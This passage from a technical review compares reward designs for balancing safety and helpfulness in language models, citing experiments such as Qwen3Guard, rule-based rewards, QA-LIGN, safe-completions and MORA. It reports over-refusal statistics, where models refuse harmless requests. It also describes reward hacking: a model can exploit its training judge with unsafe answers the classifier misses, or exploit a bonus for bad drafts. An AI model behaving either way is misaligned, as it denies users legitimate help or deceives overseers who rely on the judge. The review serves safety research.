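Suppose the harmful answer about the email account has a quality score of 3, the refusal −1 and the legal route 2. The classifier-only reward gives them 0, 1 and 1, so the model gains nothing by offering the legal route instead of refusing. The hybrid reward gives them −10, −5 and 2. The harmful answer can't score above −10, however good it is. But if the legal route began with "I can't help you get into his account", the classifier might count it as a refusal, and the hybrid reward would then give it −5 too.

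The Qwen Team trained on harmful prompts for which the model's eight trial answers had been a mix of safe and unsafe. They tested on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger Qwen model, judged the safety of the answers.

| Mode | Reward | Safe, WildGuard | Safe, Qwen3-235B | Refused | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | None (original model) | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
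| Direct | Classifier only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct | Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning | None (original model) | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning | Classifier only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning | Hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

With the classifier-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so a high refusal rate isn't necessarily over-refusal. But if the 96.6% rate covers the whole test set, the direct model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts.

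The hybrid reward raised WildGuard's safety score from about 60% to over 97% while slightly reducing refusals, so the model must have given many answers that WildGuard rated safe but that were not refusals. Qwen3-235B rated more of the answers unsafe than WildGuard did, at 13.5% of the direct answers and 16.6% of the reasoned ones. The two judges' ratings matched almost completely for the model that refused, so they differ on the kind of answer that the hybrid reward encourages. Chat quality on Arena-Hard improved slightly, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2% in reasoning mode.

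### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A classifier's verdict still gives no reason. An earlier OpenAI method, described by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided the judgement into short statements about an answer, such as "contains an apology", "refuses" or "criticises the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was

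$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each $\phi_i$ is one of these probabilities or a combination of them. The researchers wrote rules for ranking answers, generated four answers of different quality to each prompt, and chose the weights $w_i$ so that the total reward put them in the right order. Because there were only about 20 weights for each type of prompt, fitting them took minutes on a laptop.

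The method was partly a response to problems with human labels. In the first run with human safety data, the model refused every harmless test prompt and scored perfectly on safety. The data contained too few examples of labellers giving low ratings to refusals of harmless requests. After correcting this, Mu and colleagues compared three large models, with members of their own team judging the answers.

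| Training signal | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules avoided most of the over-refusal but produced a slightly less safe model than training with human labels. It required only 518 human-labelled answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

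Contrary to the usual effect of helpfulness training, reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone made a medium-sized model safer than its supervised checkpoint, even though the data contained no safety examples. Mu and colleagues suspect that the data rewarded politeness, which may correlate with safer behaviour.

### QA-LIGN's written questions

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) divides the feedback further, into 167 questions under the principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Strong language models drafted the questions and grouped them into 40 narrower topics. Some questions are yes-or-no, and failing one gives the whole topic a score of −1. Otherwise the topic gets the lowest score among its graded questions, on a scale from −1 for an F to 1 for an A.

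Averaging the topics under each principle gives three scores, which form the reward

$$r=\min\Big(s_{\text{harmless}},\;\frac{s_{\text{helpful}}+s_{\text{honest}}+s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\Big).$$

An answer that scores 1 for both helpfulness and honesty but −0.5 for harmlessness averages 0.5, and the formula lowers its reward to −0.5. Helpfulness therefore can't make up for a poor harmlessness score. But the harmlessness score is itself an average, so an answer that fails one of ten applicable topics badly and gets full marks on the other nine still scores 0.8. Safe RLHF's limit on average cost has a similar weakness, except that it averages over answers instead of topics.

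The model writes a draft, reflects on it and then revises it. With rewards $R_1$ for the draft and $R_2$ for the revision, it receives

$$R_1+R_2+10\,(R_2-R_1)$$

when the revision is better. A draft and revision that both score 0.8 earn 1.6 in total, because there is no improvement to reward. A draft that scores −0.8 followed by a revision that scores 0.8 earns 16. The formula therefore pays the model to write a bad first draft. Dineen and colleagues found that harmful drafts persisted after training and expected longer training to reduce them, but this bonus pushes the other way.

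The experiment compared QA-LIGN with DPO, starting from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. For QA-LIGN, the safety scores cover only its revised answers. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Training | Attack success, six general safety sets | Attack success, seven HarmBench attacks | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9% | 67.3% | 4.8% |
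| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4% | 43.0% | 6.5% |
| QA-LIGN, 100 steps | 18.7% | 51.8% | 0.67% |

After the same number of training steps, QA-LIGN was much safer than DPO and refused fewer harmless requests, but it was still vulnerable to half of the HarmBench attacks. Each QA-LIGN step also took more computation. By the paper's formula, an update needed $167\times5\times16=13{,}360$ queries to the judge, whereas DPO needs none.

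The DPO baseline may also be too easy to beat. Its preferred answers came from Meta's Instruct model and its rejected ones from the uncensored model. *More is Less* found that training on pairs whose answers came from different models resulted in much less safe models than training on pairs from a single source. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the questions.

### Grading severity and rewarding alternatives

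OpenAI's later method, safe-completion training, scores how harmful an answer is and rewards safe alternatives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for it with a request about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to refuse harmful requests, gave full calculations when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a slightly more suspicious wording of the same request.

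The new reward is the product

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where the helpfulness score $h$ and the safety score $s$ both run from 0 to 1. A serious violation has a safety score of 0 and a mild one falls in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering a good alternative.

For the email request, the harmful answer would have $s=0$ and so a reward of 0. If the refusal and the legal route are both fully safe and have helpfulness scores of 0.1 and 0.6, those are also their rewards. Suppose another answer adds a mildly risky hint, with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.8$. Its reward is 0.72, higher than the legal route's. Multiplying the scores gives severely harmful answers no reward, but it lets extra helpfulness compensate for a mild violation. The hybrid reward in Qwen3Guard doesn't allow this for any answer that its classifier labels unsafe.

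Yuan and colleagues trained one model to refuse and an otherwise matching model to give safe completions, then tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear. It was about as safe on clearly benign or malicious requests, though it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity.

Its safe answers to malicious requests also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. The rubric partly guarantees this gap by scoring a bare refusal 1 and a concrete, appropriate alternative 3. Ratings from outside reviewers, who judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy, are better evidence. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's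 answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

An automatic grader also rated the remaining unsafe answers as less serious on average. Comparing only unsafe answers can mislead, because a model that adds many mild failures will have a smaller share of severe ones. The reviewers avoided this problem by rating every answer, and the share they considered clearly unsafe fell by a third.

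OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the safety training alone.

### Reasons without refusal phrases

*ALTSTEER* (2026) cites several papers, including *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, as evidence of a shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. In *Refuse without Refusal* (September 2026), Kim and Kim tested which part of a refusal with an explanation causes over-refusal. They split refusals in a safety dataset into a standard phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason that followed. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 256 of these safety examples and 1,024 general instructions, changing only the form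 of the safety answers. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied.

| Safety answers in training | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal phrase in 15 wordings, and reason | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
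| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Dropping the refusal phrase and training on the reasons alone raised compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts from 39% to 71%. For Mistral 7B, it rose from 49% to 75%. The change also slightly raised compliance with harmful requests on some tests. On four harder safety sets, including HarmBench and WildJailbreak, models trained on the reasons alone were about as safe as those trained on the full refusals.

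The thank-you experiment suggests that the wording of the refusal matters less than its repetition. A friendly opening with no mention of refusal still erased 27 of the 32 points the model had gained on XSTest. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening teaches the model to link surface features of a prompt with a standard response. Reasons that name the requested act make the model focus more closely on what the user wants.

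In another test, they added the refusal phrase only to training examples containing one chosen word. Adding it to examples with "shoot" lowered compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts from 88% to 72%, while the other versions of the model stayed at 88% or above. The effect was less specific for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 36% when they added the phrase to examples with that word, but also to 42% when they added it to examples with any of the other four.

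These findings all concern supervised fine-tuning. They can help developers build a better starting model for preference tuning, but they don't show whether the benefit would remain afterward.

### MORA's combined requests

The prompts can also limit what preference data teaches. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that most safety prompts have a single, harmful purpose, so no answer can do well on both safety and helpfulness. When they sampled answers to such prompts, over 30% got the lowest helpfulness score, and raising the number of samples from 16 to 64 didn't help.

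Their scoring makes this partly inevitable, because they told the judge to rate helpfulness without regard to safety, and a refusal of a purely harmful request was bound to score badly. But the diagnosis still identifies a gap in the data, because a model can't learn to be both safe and fully helpful from prompts that don't allow both.

Multi-objective reward assimilation (MORA) uses a language model to merge a harmful request with an unrelated harmless one, for example by asking for a pasta recipe and, "by the way", how to get into someone's email. A good answer gives the recipe and declines to help with the email. The model being trained writes eight answers to each of four versions of the merged prompt, and the researchers keep a version only if it produces both safe and unsafe answers. They then pair the best safe answer with the worst unsafe one and train with ordinary DPO.

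The table shows some of their results for a supervised checkpoint of Llama 3. Each DPO run that targeted both goals used PKU-SafeRLHF and the general dataset in the first column. The harmless rate comes from AdvBench, and the helpfulness win rate is measured against the supervised checkpoint.

| General dataset | Training | Harmless | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Supervised checkpoint | 46.7% | 50.0% |
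| HelpSteer2 | DPO, helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO on both, pairs from 16 sampled answers | 99.5% | 54.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO on both, pairs from 64 sampled answers | 99.4% | 54.3% |
| UltraFeedback | DPO on both | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| UltraFeedback | MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| UltraFeedback | MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

In the helpfulness-only run, preference tuning again made a supervised checkpoint less safe, lowering its safety score by almost 17 points. MORA improved both scores and beat MO-ODPO on each.

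Huang and colleagues also trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in sequence, and report gains of 5% to 12.4% on individual goals. These figures match the gains over OrthAlign, the strongest earlier method, in one of their four set-ups, Llama 3 with UltraFeedback. The 12.4-point gain was in harmlessness, where gains over OrthAlign ranged from 1.9 to 21.2 points across the four set-ups.

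MORA uses the same loss as ordinary DPO, so its gains over DPO must come from the new data. The new prompts combined two requests, and the researchers also selected the answer pairs more carefully. Selection alone seems enough for harmlessness, since DPO on selected answers to ordinary prompts reached 99.5%. The combined prompts are more likely to explain the gain in helpfulness.

A further experiment supports this. The researchers took a model already tuned for helpfulness and trained it on 10,000 ordinary safety examples plus up to 5,000 combined ones. As they added more combined examples, the model's helpfulness rose steadily to about 73%, while its harmlessness stayed above 97%. Adding the same number of ordinary prompts instead, with answers selected in the same way, would show whether combining requests caused the improvement.

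A Pareto frontier is fixed only for a given model, dataset and training method, so better data can move it, though Huang and colleagues describe the result as breaking through a fixed one. New data might also have moved the frontier in Plaut's agent experiments, where safety and helpfulness gains fell along a line. MORA's main tests don't include jailbreaks or harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the model could still fail under attack or refuse harmless requests.

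### Conflicts worth labelling

When one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, a single label can't record both facts. Some developers discard such pairs as noise. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, argued that many of them are worth keeping. Their method looks for labels that would correct the model, whereas filtering by CHES score removes pairs whose answers are too similar.

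For each pair and each objective, they estimate how much a label would change the model. The score is

$$|m-p_k|\times\text{novelty},$$

where $m$ is the probability that the current model prefers the first answer, and $p_k$ is a small estimator's prediction that objective $k$ favours it. Novelty is high when the label would push the model in a direction that earlier labels for that objective haven't covered.

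Suppose the model prefers a detailed harmful answer to a refusal with probability 0.9. If the helpfulness estimator also gives 0.9, the model would learn almost nothing from a helpfulness label. If the harmlessness estimator gives 0.2, it differs from the model by 0.7, and a harmlessness label is probably worth collecting. Because the two estimators are also 0.7 apart, any model's preference must differ from at least one of them by 0.35 or more. A pair on which the estimators conflict is therefore likely to be informative, unless the model has already learned the same thing from earlier labels.

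Vu and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, using 1,800 labels per run. Excluding every conflict lowered the average reward in all nine cases. On PKU-SafeRLHF, conflicts made up 50% to 60% of the pairs that the method chose. Qwen3.5-9B reached an average reward of 10.72 on that dataset with the method and 9.37 with randomly chosen labels. On HelpSteer, which has five objectives, the averages were 69.55 and 69.46, a difference smaller than the variation between evaluation runs.

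The experiment shows that discarding all conflicts is a mistake. To show that the score separates useful conflicts from useless ones, the researchers would have to train on high-scoring and low-scoring conflicts separately. Average reward is also an indirect measure of safety, because it can rise without the unsafe rate falling.

### Judges that training can exploit

All these training rewards, and MORA's selection of pairs, depend on an automatic judge. A model can learn to score higher with that judge without becoming safer, so the most useful safeguard is to test the model with a different judge.

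| Study | Judge used in training | Judge used in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Team | Qwen3Guard and a helpfulness model | WildGuard and Qwen3-235B |
| Mu and colleagues | Language model checking written statements | The same checks, the team's own moderation model, Llama Guard 2 and the researchers |
| Yuan and colleagues | Safety and helpfulness reward models | A reasoning model and outside reviewers |
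| Dineen and colleagues | The uncensored starting model | Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o-mini |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 and a reward model | Llama Guard 3 for harmlessness |
| Vu and colleagues | Reward models | The same reward models, and GPT-4o |

MORA's safety results are the least protected against classifier errors. Llama Guard 3 classified answers as safe or unsafe during training and also scored the finished model, so the model could score higher by giving unsafe answers that Llama Guard 3 fails to detect.

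Separate judges can still share errors. The Qwen Team deliberately kept Qwen3Guard out of the safety tests, but one of the two test judges was Qwen3-235B, a version of which had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. Qwen3-235B was still the stricter judge, though this connection might have been expected to favour the trained model.

Dineen and colleagues argue that to exploit the reward, a model would have to produce text that is misjudged on all 167 of their questions at once. But a single language model answers every question, so a writing style that causes an error on one could cause errors on many. Because the questions are fixed, a kind of harm that none of them covers can also go unpenalized.

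Mu and colleagues checked their judges against human labels. The largest judge matched the labels on 93.6% of the statements, and the smallest on 43.8%. When they trained the same model with judges of different sizes, its safety hardly changed, but smaller judges made it refuse more harmless requests. A developer who measured only the unsafe rate would have missed the extra refusals.
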